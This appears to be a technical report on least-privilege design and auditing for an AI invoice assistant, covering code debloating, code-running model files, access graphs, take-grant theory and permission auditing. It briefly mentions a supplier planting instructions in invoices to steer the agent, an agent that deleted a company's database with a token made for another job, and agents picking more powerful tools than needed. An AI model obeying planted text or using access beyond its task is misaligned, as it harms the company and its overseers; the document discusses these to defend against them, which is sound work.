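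The study used ten jobs on four frameworks, with more than 300 libraries, to test a tool that removes unnecessary code. Depending on the job, 46–72% of the CPU code and 66–75% of the GPU code was unnecessary. More than 80% of the sections of GPU code that the tool removed were for other types of GPU. A company that knows which GPU it will use could leave those sections out by building the framework for that GPU alone.

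The benefit of removing training code is less clear. In PyTorch's main GPU library, 94–96% of the CPU functions that a model used in either training or inference were used in both. Each job used fewer than 10% of the library's functions, so most of the unused CPU code served neither purpose for the models tested. Only 24–42% of the GPU routines were used in both, so a library built only for inference could leave out more of those.

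Zhang and Ali-Eldin's newer tool, MergeShuffle, works on a library after another tool has identified the necessary code. It overwrites the unused code with an instruction that interrupts the program, then packs the remaining pieces closer together. This made library files up to 60% smaller. If the program later tries to run overwritten code, it stops.

### What removal can break

Most of these tools treat code as unnecessary if a test run didn't use it, so the result is only as good as the test. *The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023) tested Cimplifier and a similar tool, SlimToolKit, on the 20 most downloaded application containers on Docker Hub, a public library of images. The researchers counted a reduced container as a success if it could still perform the tasks they had used to decide what to keep. Cimplifier succeeded with only 7 of the 20 containers and SlimToolKit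 with 8.

Both tools failed to record some file accesses. They also began recording only after the container had started, so they could delete files that it needed during start-up, such as GPU libraries. SlimToolKit also saved changes made during the test, so a reduced database container still held the records that the researchers had inserted. If a company tested its invoice assistant with real invoices, it could accidentally distribute them with the image.

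The researchers' own system does the recording in the container's file system and worked on all 20 containers. *BLAFS* (2026), which proposes the same kind of file system, still describes existing removal tools as often limited in effectiveness and robustness.

A container that passes the test may still fail later, when somebody uses a rarely needed function. A crash is easy to notice, but *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) warns that removing necessary code can also change how a program behaves and so create new vulnerabilities. For example, a program might skip a security check if it can't find the module that performs it.

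Developers run less risk if they start by not installing software that the system's job clearly doesn't involve. They can then delete whole packages whose purpose they understand. Deleting individual files or functions because a test didn't use them is riskier and requires a much wider set of tests.

### Model files that run code

A model is mostly a large collection of numbers, but loading one can also run code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. One is through pickle, a Python format for saving data, because a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. The other is through custom Python files, which developers supply with some models because the standard software doesn't support their new designs. If a user sets `trust_remote_code=True` in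 Transformers, a popular library for running models, the library downloads these files and runs them.

In both cases the code has all the rights of the program that loads the model. In the invoice assistant, it could read the tokens and the invoices before the model had processed any messages. Even if the model's publisher is honest, an attacker might have taken over their account or altered a stored copy of the model.

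Siddiq and colleagues examined five model-sharing platforms: Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. About 45,000 repositories contained custom loading code. On Hugging Face, by far the largest platform, such repositories made up 1.74% of the total. The researchers found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run when somebody loads the model, and they checked only those files for weaknesses.

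The scanner Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and 31.9% of those on OpenCSG, but most of its findings were minor, such as fragile error handling. Semgrep, another scanner, flagged 4.6% on Hugging Face, most often for unsafe loading of data in formats such as pickle. A search for known signs of malware matched 7.0%, but over four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, so the study doesn't show how many models are malicious. It did find that tens of thousands of repositories come with code for the user's machine to run, and the researchers cite earlier work that found malicious pickle files stealing credentials.

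When the researchers reviewed the five platforms in October 2025, only Hugging Face automatically scanned uploads for malware, and its scanners look for known patterns. OpenMMLab relied on human reviewers. None of the platforms ran custom code in a full sandbox when loading a model.

Users can avoid both problems by using the SafeTensors format instead of pickle and leaving `trust_remote_code` off. SafeTensors stores a model's numbers without executable code, and leaving `trust_remote_code` off prevents the library from running the repository's Python files. Users need both measures because a SafeTensors file doesn't protect against a separate Python file in the same repository.

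A company that must use a model with custom code can review the code and then specify the exact version to load. This stops later changes to the repository from reaching the company's server, but doesn't make that version safe. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse the two settings, and that many believe the trust setting only permits loading descriptive information about the model.

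### The invoice assistant's component list

The assistant's job is narrow, so the company can make most of these decisions from the job description:

| Component | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inference library | keep, built for this server's GPU | runs the model |
| GPU driver and its libraries | keep | the inference library depends on them |
| Model file | keep as SafeTensors, outside the image | contains no code, and the company can replace it without rebuilding the image |
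| Python code from the model's repository | leave out | the company can choose a model that the library already supports |
| Mail and accounting API clients | keep | read invoices and create drafts |
| PDF converter, including text recognition for scans | keep in a separate container | processes files from strangers |
| Plug-ins for sending mail, browsing and running commands | remove | not part of the job |
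| Training tools, sample data and notebooks | remove | the assistant only runs a finished model |
| Compilers, header files and package installers | remove from the finished image | needed only to build it |
| Security certificates, fonts and time-zone data | keep | small, and a short test may not use them all |

The company shouldn't rely on a test run alone to decide which components to remove. Suppose one supplier sends a scanned invoice every three months. A week of normal use might not include a scan, in which case a removal tool would delete the text-recognition library and the next scanned invoice would fail. The company should keep that library because reading scanned invoices is part of the job. It can then test the finished software image with a year's worth of invoices, including unusual ones such as credit notes and password-protected files.

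Some of these removals overlap with protections in the assistant's kernel profile. Landlock already prevents the assistant from opening files outside its permitted list, so an unused program elsewhere in the image is hard to exploit. Deleting the program still helps if the Landlock rules contain a mistake, and the company no longer has to install security updates for it. Landlock can't restrict unused functions inside a library the assistant has to load, so the company relies on smaller builds and separate processes for those.

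An update can also bring back components the company has removed, because a new version of the inference library may depend on packages that the old one didn't. The company should therefore write its choices into the image's build recipe, instead of deleting files by hand, and compare the lists of installed packages before and after every update.

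## How can access be traced across the life cycle and the dependencies?

An update can change both who has access to an AI system and which packages it contains. The invoice assistant's access matrix describes the running system on one day. Other people and programs needed access earlier to build the system, and some of their rights may still work. The matrix also lists only direct rights, so it leaves out what a principal can do through a library or service that someone else maintains.

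### Access at each stage

Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant's model on two years of its own invoices. Each stage of the assistant's life then involves different access:

| Stage | Who and what holds access | Record that shows it | Rights that should end with the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | a data engineer and an export script, which read two years of invoices | the mail service's log, the approved export request | the script's token, the engineer's access to the mailbox |
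| Training | the training job and its developers, who read the data set and write the model | the job's settings, the data store's log | the job's access to the data set, temporary copies |
| Packaging | the build service, which reads the code and model, downloads packages and signs the image | build provenance, bill of materials | passwords and tokens used during the build |
| Deployment | the server administrator, who installs the image and creates tokens | change record, list of issued tokens | temporary administrator rights |
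| Operation | the assistant, the clerk and the administrator | API, kernel and delegation logs | each short-lived token, when the run finishes |
| Update | the build service and administrator again, with the old and new versions side by side | new provenance, comparison of old and new rights | the old version's tokens |
| Retirement | anyone with a leftover token, backup or copy of the model | records of revocation and deletion | everything, including the shared folder and the firewall rules |

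Nothing stops working if someone forgets the last column. The company needs the export script's token for one afternoon, but the token gives access to two years of correspondence until somebody revokes it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token created for another job.

A deleted credential can remain in a container image. The image keeps all its layers, so if one build step copies in a token and a later step removes it, anyone who downloads the image can still extract the token from the earlier layer. Similarly, retiring the assistant by deleting its server doesn't cancel its rights at the mail and accounting services, because those services store them separately.

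Deleting a data set does not revoke the access that training creates. A fine-tuned model may reproduce parts of its training data, so someone who can query or copy the model might still learn a supplier's bank details. The company therefore has to know which data went into each version of the model. In its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asks for audit evidence that stays traceable between model versions, training data and deployed systems.

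### A graph of six nodes

To find out what a principal can reach through others, the company can draw the system as a graph. The nodes are principals, components and resources, and the edges are "holds a right", "runs inside", "can call" and "delegates to".

Suppose the next version of the assistant may call a workflow service, which sends documents to managers for approval and can also start payments. The developers have also moved the PDF library back into the assistant's main process to save time. Leaving out the accounting system, the graph has six nodes:

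```
clerk            -- delegates to --------------------------> assistant
clerk            -- holds a right (read, move, delete) ----> Invoices folder
PDF library      -- runs inside ---------------------------> assistant
assistant        -- holds a right (read) ------------------> Invoices folder
assistant        -- can call ------------------------------> workflow service
workflow service -- holds a right (start) -----------------> payments
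```

The first, third and fifth edges each lead from a node to something it can act through. The library can act through the assistant because it shares the assistant's process and therefore the assistant's token.

Let D(p) be the rights that node p holds directly. Let Reach(p) contain p itself and every node that one can get to from p by following "delegates to", "runs inside" and "can call" edges. The effective access of p is then

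E(p) = ⋃ D(q), for all q in Reach(p).

A program can compute this quickly, in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. For this graph it gives:

| Node | Direct rights | Effective access |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, move and delete in the Invoices folder | the same, and start payments |
| Assistant | read the Invoices folder | the same, and start payments |
| PDF library | none | read the Invoices folder, start payments |
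| Workflow service | start payments | start payments |

The PDF library has been granted no rights, but it is three steps from the company's money and processes files from strangers. If the developers put the library back in its own container, its "runs inside" edge disappears and it has no effective access. The clerk and the assistant can still reach payments, so the company also has to look at the workflow service.

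The four kinds of edge don't capture the influence of an agent that has no access to some data but can approve another principal's request for it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this gatekeeping and argues that ordinary permission reviews can miss it. A reviewer can include it by adding an edge from the approver to whoever receives the approved right.

### When the graph overstates access

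The computation assumes that the workflow service will perform any action it can for any caller. Some services do this, and they are confused deputies. A well-built service checks what each caller is allowed to request. If the assistant's token only allows it to submit documents for approval, the service will reject its request for a payment, so the assistant can't use that path in the graph to make one.

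A more accurate graph labels each "can call" edge with the operations that the service accepts from that caller. The assistant then gains only those operations, so its effective access no longer includes the payment right. Neither does that of the clerk or the library, because their paths both run through the assistant.

The labels can make the graph understate the assistant's access, though. Suppose the workflow service automatically approves and pays any invoice under €500. The assistant submits an invoice, which its token allows, and the service starts the payment itself. A reviewer who has read only the token's scopes would miss this. The unlabelled graph is therefore useful as an upper limit on access, and removing a path from it requires evidence of how the called service behaves.

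Parisel chooses the cautious option, a graph that connects agent U to agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, because an agent that hands out a task also reads the answer, which may contain planted instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach. Parisel describes this as a measure of exposure and doesn't claim that every path gives one agent real control over another.

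Such a graph can connect nearly everything in a large company, so Parisel drops links whose "blast radius" is below a threshold that the company sets. If the smallest unit of the company that contains both resources is D levels below the top, the radius is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. The radius is between 0.5 and 1 for resources in different departments (D = 0), and between 0.125 and 0.25 for resources that share only a department (D = 1).

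A company that sets its threshold at 0.3 would keep only the links between departments. If the Invoices folder, the workflow service and the payments all belong to the finance department, the assistant's path to payments would disappear from the graph. Parisel intends the method to supplement ordinary access control, and a company that used it alone could miss serious risks within a department.

### Whether a right can ever leak

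The graph shows what each principal can reach today, but some rights let their holder create or pass on other rights. An administrator can issue a new token, and some agents can create sub-agents. A reviewer might therefore ask whether any sequence of permitted steps could give the assistant the right to start payments.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. Their model starts from an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a series of simple operations that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (a row) or an object (a column). A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. The starting matrix is "safe" for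 that right if no sequence does.

The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and changes its state according to fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape as a subject, and the symbol in the cell as a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right that represents the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces these rights and, if the machine needs more tape, creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

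This doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to grammars: no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can still prove that the grammar of one programming language isn't. The answer also becomes computable if the commands are simple enough:

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
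|---|---|
| None | no |
| Commands never delete anything, but may test for two rights at once | no |
| Commands never delete anything, and test for at most one right | yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | yes, though probably slowly in the worst case |
| Commands can't create subjects or objects | yes, though probably slowly in the worst case |
| Only the four take-grant rules apply | yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

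The two rows on commands that never delete anything come from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, summarised in Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 proof about the difficulty of the problem for systems whose commands perform a single operation, and gave a corrected proof. Such systems are too simple to be of much use, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations.

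An owner can always give a right away, so the answer to whether a right can leak is usually a trivial yes. The 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues therefore suggests removing trusted subjects from the matrix first. The company would assume that its administrator won't hand out payment rights, then ask whether the assistant, the library and the workflow service could obtain them without the administrator's help. If none of them can create principals or pass on rights, the matrix can't change and the simple graph search is enough. The question is much harder to answer if an agent can create sub-agents and give them tokens.

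A right that exists only briefly still counts as a leak. In one of the paper's examples, a subject reads a file through another subject, which the model represents by adding the read right and immediately deleting it. The matrix ends up unchanged, but the data may have moved in the meantime. By the same logic, a review of the assistant's access has to include tokens that last five minutes.

### Take-grant

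The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year as the undecidability proof. In this system, called the take-grant model, one can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size. The graph can change in only four ways. A subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that the node holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject holds. A subject can also create a new node, with any rights over it, and remove its own rights over a node.

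Bishop distinguishes between sharing a right, which may need its holder's cooperation, and stealing it, which happens without any original holder giving it away. A subject x can steal a right over y if x doesn't already have it, some node s does, and x can obtain the take right over s. By this definition, the server administrator can steal the assistant's right to the Invoices folder. The administrator has no right to the folder but can read the assistant's token file, which amounts to a take right over the assistant.

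When two subjects cooperate, a take or grant edge between them can carry rights in both directions, even though the edge points only one way. For example, the administrator can take rights from the assistant, but it can also pass rights to the assistant if the two cooperate. The assistant first creates a new node over which it has both take and grant rights. The administrator takes the grant right over this node from the assistant and uses it to give the node another right, which the assistant then takes. This matters for groups of agents, where an attacker may control both ends of an edge.

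Information can also spread when no rights change. If the assistant reads an invoice and writes its contents into a draft, anyone who can read the draft can see what was in the invoice. Bishop uses a separate set of rules for such flows, because a graph of rights alone would not show them.

Few real systems follow the four take-grant rules exactly, and the rules can't express an approval step or an expiry date, for example. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes in its abstract that a suitably extended model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems. For the invoice assistant, the more useful lesson may be that it's easier to work out where rights could go when a system has fewer ways to create them and pass them on.

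### Records that feed the graph

A graph is only as good as its list of nodes and edges, and no single record contains all of them:

| Record | What it adds to the graph | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | components, and which ones depend on which | their rights, and the process each runs in |
| Build provenance | the source, builder and inputs of a finished image | what the program may do once it runs |
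| Identity records | accounts and tokens, with their scopes, owners and expiry dates | copies of tokens, and the programs that can read them |
| Delegation log | who passed which rights to whom, and for what task | the influence of text that the agent has read |
| Kernel log | programs started, files opened, network connections | the content of encrypted traffic, and which library acted |
| API log | each operation, its object and the token used | the program behind the token |

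A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system, with their versions and suppliers. The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Recent versions of both can also describe models and data sets, and such a list is often called an AI bill of materials. In CycloneDX, the entry for an invented PDF library might look like this:

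```
{ "type": "library",
  "name": "pdf-text",
  "version": "4.2.0",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/pdf-text@4.2.0" }
```

This entry is the same whether the library runs beside the mail token or in a container with no network access. It would also stay the same if the company tested the image on an empty mailbox and then gave it a token for the whole department's mail, because the software wouldn't have changed. Rights belong to the process that loads the library, and the company usually sets them after the build. CycloneDX can also list outside services, with their addresses and whether they require authentication. The workflow service could therefore appear in the list, but an ordinary entry wouldn't show that the service can start payments or what the assistant's token allows there.

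Build provenance is a signed statement of how a piece of software was built. With in-toto, a framework for such statements, the project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Each step then produces a signed list of fingerprints for its input and output files, so a verifier can detect whether a file was swapped between steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build service protects its provenance. At the third build level, the service must prevent the project's build steps from accessing its signing key, which is an application of least privilege. A valid signature doesn't make the software safe, because the provenance can accurately record that the developers included a malicious library.

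Delegation logs connect a person's request to the programs that acted on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes each tool call by seven items: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time or session, and evidence of where the relevant content came from. A token obtained through token exchange can identify the clerk and the assistant, but not where the content came from. If text planted by a supplier led the assistant to create a false draft, a log of delegated rights would show only that the clerk delegated to the assistant, which called the accounting API. The review therefore keeps a second graph to track how information moves. The mailbox belongs in both graphs because the assistant needs a right to read it and it contains text from strangers.

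Kernel and API logs record what happened, so they don't show rights that nobody has used. They can also be incomplete. The kernel can log that the assistant connected to the mail service, but not which message it read, because the connection is encrypted. The mail service can log which message it returned, but some services log reads only if the customer turns that on.

The records become much more useful when they share identifiers. If somebody announces a serious flaw in the PDF library, the company can work through them in order:

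1. It searches its bills of materials for images that contain the faulty version.
2. It matches the images' digests (their fingerprints) with its deployment records to find out which ones are running.
3. It checks which process loads the library and which tokens that process can read.
4. It looks up those tokens' scopes in the identity records and follows the graph from there.
5. It searches the API logs for anything unusual that those tokens did.

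The trail is lost if two programs share a token, because the API log can't distinguish between them.

### Checking again after a change

Even a complete graph goes out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends independent assessments at least once a year, and extra ones after significant changes such as a new model or a security incident. A faster response would be useful for an agent that acts every few seconds.

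Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's rights to the evidence that justifies them, such as a test report. The system checks that the report is valid, meaning authentic and not expired, and applicable, meaning that the conditions of the test still hold. If the company tested the invoice assistant only on German invoices and then acquires a Polish firm, the test report is still valid but doesn't apply to the new firm's invoices.

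A dependency graph connects each piece of evidence to the conditions it assumes and the rights it supports. When something changes, the system rechecks only the evidence connected to it. A policy then determines which rights the remaining evidence justifies, up to a fixed ceiling. If the agent's rights have changed, the system increases a version number called the epoch. Every approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and a gateway rejects the action if that epoch is out of date.

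Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent with a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same, but the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent's largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could only propose simulated trades. It regained its rights when the market returned to the evaluated conditions. Under a more tolerant policy, the same market change left the agent free to trade real money up to $5,000. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its rights, because the earlier tests had covered the old model, but changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect. When the agent presented an order approved under an earlier epoch, the gateway rejected it before it reached the broker.

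These tests show that the software follows its own rules. The same person designed the framework, the prototype and the tests, and the tests supplied each change directly, so they don't show how reliably the software would notice a change in practice. They also don't cover changes just after the gateway's check, while an outside broker is processing the order.

The largest gap is missing dependencies. Shajari acknowledges that the prototype relies on declared dependencies and that the tests don't show what happens when one is absent. Suppose the workflow service could only route documents when the company approved the assistant, and the service's supplier added payments six months later. The assistant's code, model, tokens and bill of materials would not change. If nobody had recorded that the assistant's approval depended on what the workflow service could do, the supplier's update would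 not trigger a check. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in a similar way, when staff widened its rights long after its authors had finished the code.

The company can find some missing edges by comparing the graph with its logs. For example, the kernel log may contain a connection to a service that isn't in the graph. This comparison won't reveal the new payment function, because the assistant hasn't used it yet. The company could require the supplier to announce new functions, and it could make the assistant's right to call the service expire every three months. Someone would then have to check what the service can do before renewing that right.

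## How does an auditor tell needed access from excess access?

If the invoice assistant's rights expire every three months, whoever renews them has to decide which ones it still needs. The logs and the access graph aren't enough to decide this, because they show only what the assistant has done and what it is allowed to do. Its job may require something it hasn't done yet, or less than it has been doing.

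Let G be the set of rights granted to the system, and U the set of rights seen in use during some period. Let N be the set of needed rights, meaning the smallest set with which the system can do its whole job, including the rare parts. Excess access is then

G − N,

the rights in G that are not in N. An auditor can collect G from policies, tokens and settings, and U from logs. Nobody can observe N directly, because it depends on what would happen if the system lacked each right.

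If an auditor treats the rights a system has used (U) as the rights it needs (N) and removes the rest, the system loses rights that it needs but hasn't used yet. It also keeps any right that it used when a weaker one would have been enough.

Collecting G once isn't enough either, because a provider can change it. Many cloud customers rely on ready-made policies that the provider maintains. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally gave one of these policies the right to read stored files in December 2021. AWS had meant the policy to allow access only to descriptive information about the files.

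### Four ways to estimate the needed set

| Method | Rights it may wrongly keep | Rights it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and configuration | those in code that never runs | those used through plug-ins or libraries that the analysis can't follow |
| Record use | those used for convenience or only while loading | those for rare tasks and recovery |
| Remove a right and rerun the acceptance tests | those that a test uses but the job doesn't | those for situations without a test |
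| Ask the owner for a written justification | those requested "just in case" | those nobody remembers |

Reading the code sets an upper limit on what a program can do, as *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) explains. If no path through the code leads to an operation, the auditor can exclude the right to perform it. But the limit is often loose, and it holds only if the analysis can follow all the code. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, notes that such analysis struggles with interpreted languages, such as Python, and with libraries loaded at runtime. Because an agent's model chooses which tools to call, the upper limit for an agent may be its entire tool list.

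Recorded use usually understates the access a system needs. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs a container with many settings and workloads and records its system calls. The database Redis, for example, starts writing to disk once clients store data in it, so a filter built from a run without clients blocks those writes. For 15 selected container images that showed large differences, varying the start-up options revealed 11% more system calls on average, and varying the workload 22% more. In wider samples, 51% of 167 images made at least 5% more system calls with different options, and 39% of 71 images did so with different workloads.

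Recordings can also contain too much. *SysComb* (2026) points out that strace, a standard Linux recording tool, starts recording before the program has loaded, so it also captures system calls that the program needs only for loading. A filter based on the recording then permits those calls for as long as the program runs.

Owners know about rare events that don't appear in any test or log, but they also tend to ask for too much. One application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another, 517 of 570 permissions belonged to a deployment tool. A useful justification specifies the operation and the resource, the event that requires the right, how often that event happens, and what fails without the right. The auditor can check each of these, but not a claim like "we may need it later".

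### What happens when the needed set is known

In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) studied tools that remove unnecessary code. Code isn't the same as access rights, but they had a trustworthy version of N, which access auditors usually lack. Two researchers independently worked through 11 programs by hand, keeping only the code for one chosen function and its error handling. Their versions agreed closely.

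The study then measured two kinds of error, which apply equally well to rights. If K is the set that an auditor decides to keep, then

false removal = |N − K| / |N|, and false retention = |K − N| / |G − N|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Three tools that relied on test runs wrongly removed 55–73% of the needed lines on average. Three tools that analysed the code without running it wrongly removed only 0–6% of the needed functions, but kept 66–85% of the unnecessary ones.

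More tests would not have prevented every removal of needed code. In `mkdir`, the Linux command that creates directories, some error-handling code runs only if the operating system fails to create one. The test suites never caused such a failure, so one tool deleted the code. An auditor can likewise mistake access needed only during a failure for excess access, so tests of access rights should include outages, full disks and expired tokens.

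### How well automatic policy generators work

Several programs generate kernel profiles from code or from recorded use. Kang and colleagues compared their tool with Confine, which analyses code, on 54 container images. In about 80% of the containers, Confine's profile permitted over 100 more system calls than theirs. *From Hypervisor to Container* cites a trace-based generator that captured 96.4–99.8% of the necessary system calls, but one missing call can stop a program. The survey treats the problem of keeping profiles strict without breaking applications as unsolved.

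Kang and colleagues let the operator choose a compromise. They give each policy a functionality score, which is the share of tested environments in which the policy allows every system call and root power the container used. A score of 1 means the policy covers every tested environment, but the container may need other access in production.

An auditor who doubts that a right is needed can also have it checked at each use, instead of allowing or blocking it permanently. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that permits every system call that code analysis finds, but checks the rare or doubtful ones when the program makes them. The system reconstructs the chain of functions that led to the call and refuses the call if the chain doesn't match the program's code. An attacker who has taken over the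 program then can't make the call from just anywhere.

For cloud permissions, the usual evidence is the provider's log. AWS's policy generator builds policies from logs of API calls, according to the company's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. The generator covers at most 90 days, so it can miss a yearly task, according to *Least privilege IAM without blocking your team*, a blog post by the company Private DevOps. The same post lists problems with a related AWS report on when an identity last used each permission. That report includes failed attempts, and it omits reads of stored files and `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to another service. Omitting `iam:PassRole` is a serious gap because an attacker can use that right to gain more access, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta.

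*Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the AWS generator regularly, but warns that its policies "might be too strict" and may need loosening by hand. To avoid this problem, *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) proposes narrowing each existing rule to fit the log instead of writing a new policy. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested their narrowed policies on requests they had set aside, and the policies allowed those too. This is good evidence that the policies weren't fitted too closely to the log, though the test reveals little about events too rare to appear in either set.

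Generators that read code can work before anyone deploys the software. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 94.8% coverage in extracting the permissions needed by 8,322 small cloud programs on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 open-source applications on AWS and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. Their estimate of needed permissions depends partly on the granted ones, because their software discards any permission the developer hadn't granted and restores some granted permissions it can't trace in the code.

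They also tested whether five of the applications still worked with fewer permissions. One could not run, and the other four contained 31 functions. On an emulator of AWS, 29 of these functions behaved as before. On AWS itself 21 did, and nine of the remaining ten never ran because of deployment problems. Both totals include functions that failed in the same way before and after the change, so only 15 worked on AWS in both versions. The researchers attribute one real failure to the reduced permissions, after their software missed a call made through a third-party library. The low number of failures is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

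### How to run a removal test

A removal test compares the same system with and without a right:

1. Run the acceptance tests with all rights in place and record the results.
2. Remove the right, then try to use it directly to confirm that the system refuses.
3. Rerun the same tests.
4. If a test fails, restore the right and check that the test passes again.

Without step 2, a test could pass only because the removal never took effect. Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked for this, and AWS or the emulator refused every operation they tried.

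Testing agents takes extra care because the same test can pass one day and fail the next. If 590 of 600 runs succeed with an access right and 588 succeed without it, the difference may be chance. An agent may also get around the missing right by using another one, so the auditor should compare which rights the agent used as well as whether it finished.

Removing rights one at a time can also mislead the auditor. Suppose the assistant can restore a lost file through either of two folders. Removing access to just one folder passes the test, but removing access to both makes recovery impossible. The auditor therefore needs to run a final test with all the proposed removals in place.

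Removing access can also disable a safeguard. Bilal and colleagues tested a tool that deleted a check from `rm`, the Linux command that removes files. When the tool ran its tests on the altered command, the command deleted part of the test system. A company should run removal tests on a copy of its system, with invented invoices and no real money.

### The invoice assistant's 24 rights

Suppose the company's pilot version of the invoice assistant holds 24 rights, and an auditor records which ones it uses in 600 test runs, each with one invoice. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is ordinary:

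| Where | Used (9) | Unused but needed (1) | Excess (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | read the Invoices folder | – | read other folders, move mail, delete mail, send mail, change mail rules |
| Accounting system | create drafts | – | change drafts, delete drafts, post entries, read the ledger, edit suppliers, start payments |
| Server | read the model file, read the token file, read the working directory, write to the working directory, use the GPU, connect to the mail API, connect to the accounting API | read the backup folder | run a command shell, read other programs' files, connect to other websites |

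The assistant keeps a list of the invoices it has handled. At the end of each month, the server archives this list and starts a new one. If the archiving fails, the assistant has to restore the list from the backup folder, or it will enter old invoices again. None of the 600 runs included such a failure.

If the auditor assumes that only the used rights are needed, 15 rights look like excess. Removing all 15 and repeating the 600 runs doesn't reveal the mistake, because the tests don't include a failed archive. The auditor discovers it after asking for a written justification for each unused right, when the server administrator describes the month-end recovery. The auditor then adds a test in which the archiving fails. The test fails without the right to read the backup folder and passes with it.

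Nobody can justify the other 14, so they are excess. If the assistant needs all nine rights it used, keeping only those nine would have given a false-removal rate of 1 in 10 and no false retention. The company could issue the recovery right only when the archiving fails, so the assistant doesn't hold it for the rest of the month.

### What 600 runs can show

Suppose the assistant needs a particular right in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it never needs the right in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

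p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A right that goes unused in 600 test runs may still be necessary in up to about 0.5% of runs, or 50 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the assistant needed the right more often than that, the test would have shown it at least 95% of the time. Lowering the limit to one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test runs without a single use.

This limit applies to one right at a time. To be 95% confident about all 15 unused rights together, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises the limit for each to about 0.95% of runs.

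The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The test runs are a random sample of the assistant's future work. If they all come from the middle of the month, no number of them will reveal a month-end task.
- The runs are independent. If the company tests 20 invoices 30 times each, the result may be worth little more than 20 runs, for which the limit is about 14%.
- The log records every use.
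- The system stays the same, and so does the mix of work it receives.

Agents often violate the last assumption. A new model may try tools in a different order, and a reworded prompt may change what the agent does after an error. The 600 earlier runs then came from a system that no longer exists, so the auditor should start the count again. By contrast, *RVDebloater* (2026) examined the built-in software of robotic vehicles, which behaves much the same on every trip. Ten recorded missions were enough to find every function that the test missions needed, and further recordings added none.

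The limit also applies only to ordinary work. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice doesn't choose the invoice at random, and may first try a right that the assistant never used in testing.

### Use does not prove need

The auditor also needs to check the nine rights that were used. ToolPrivBench showed that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. If the assistant could search the whole mailbox, it might find every invoice that way, and the log would record 600 uses of the search right. An automatic policy generator would then include that right.

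To find rights that the assistant uses but doesn't need, the auditor can look for a weaker substitute for each one, such as reading one folder instead of searching the mailbox, and rerun the tests with only the substitute. If the tests pass, the original right is excess, however often the assistant used it. A job description helps because it doesn't depend on which rights the model tends to use. For example, if the job is to read invoices from one folder, the assistant doesn't need to search the whole mailbox.

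### Why a raw count misleads

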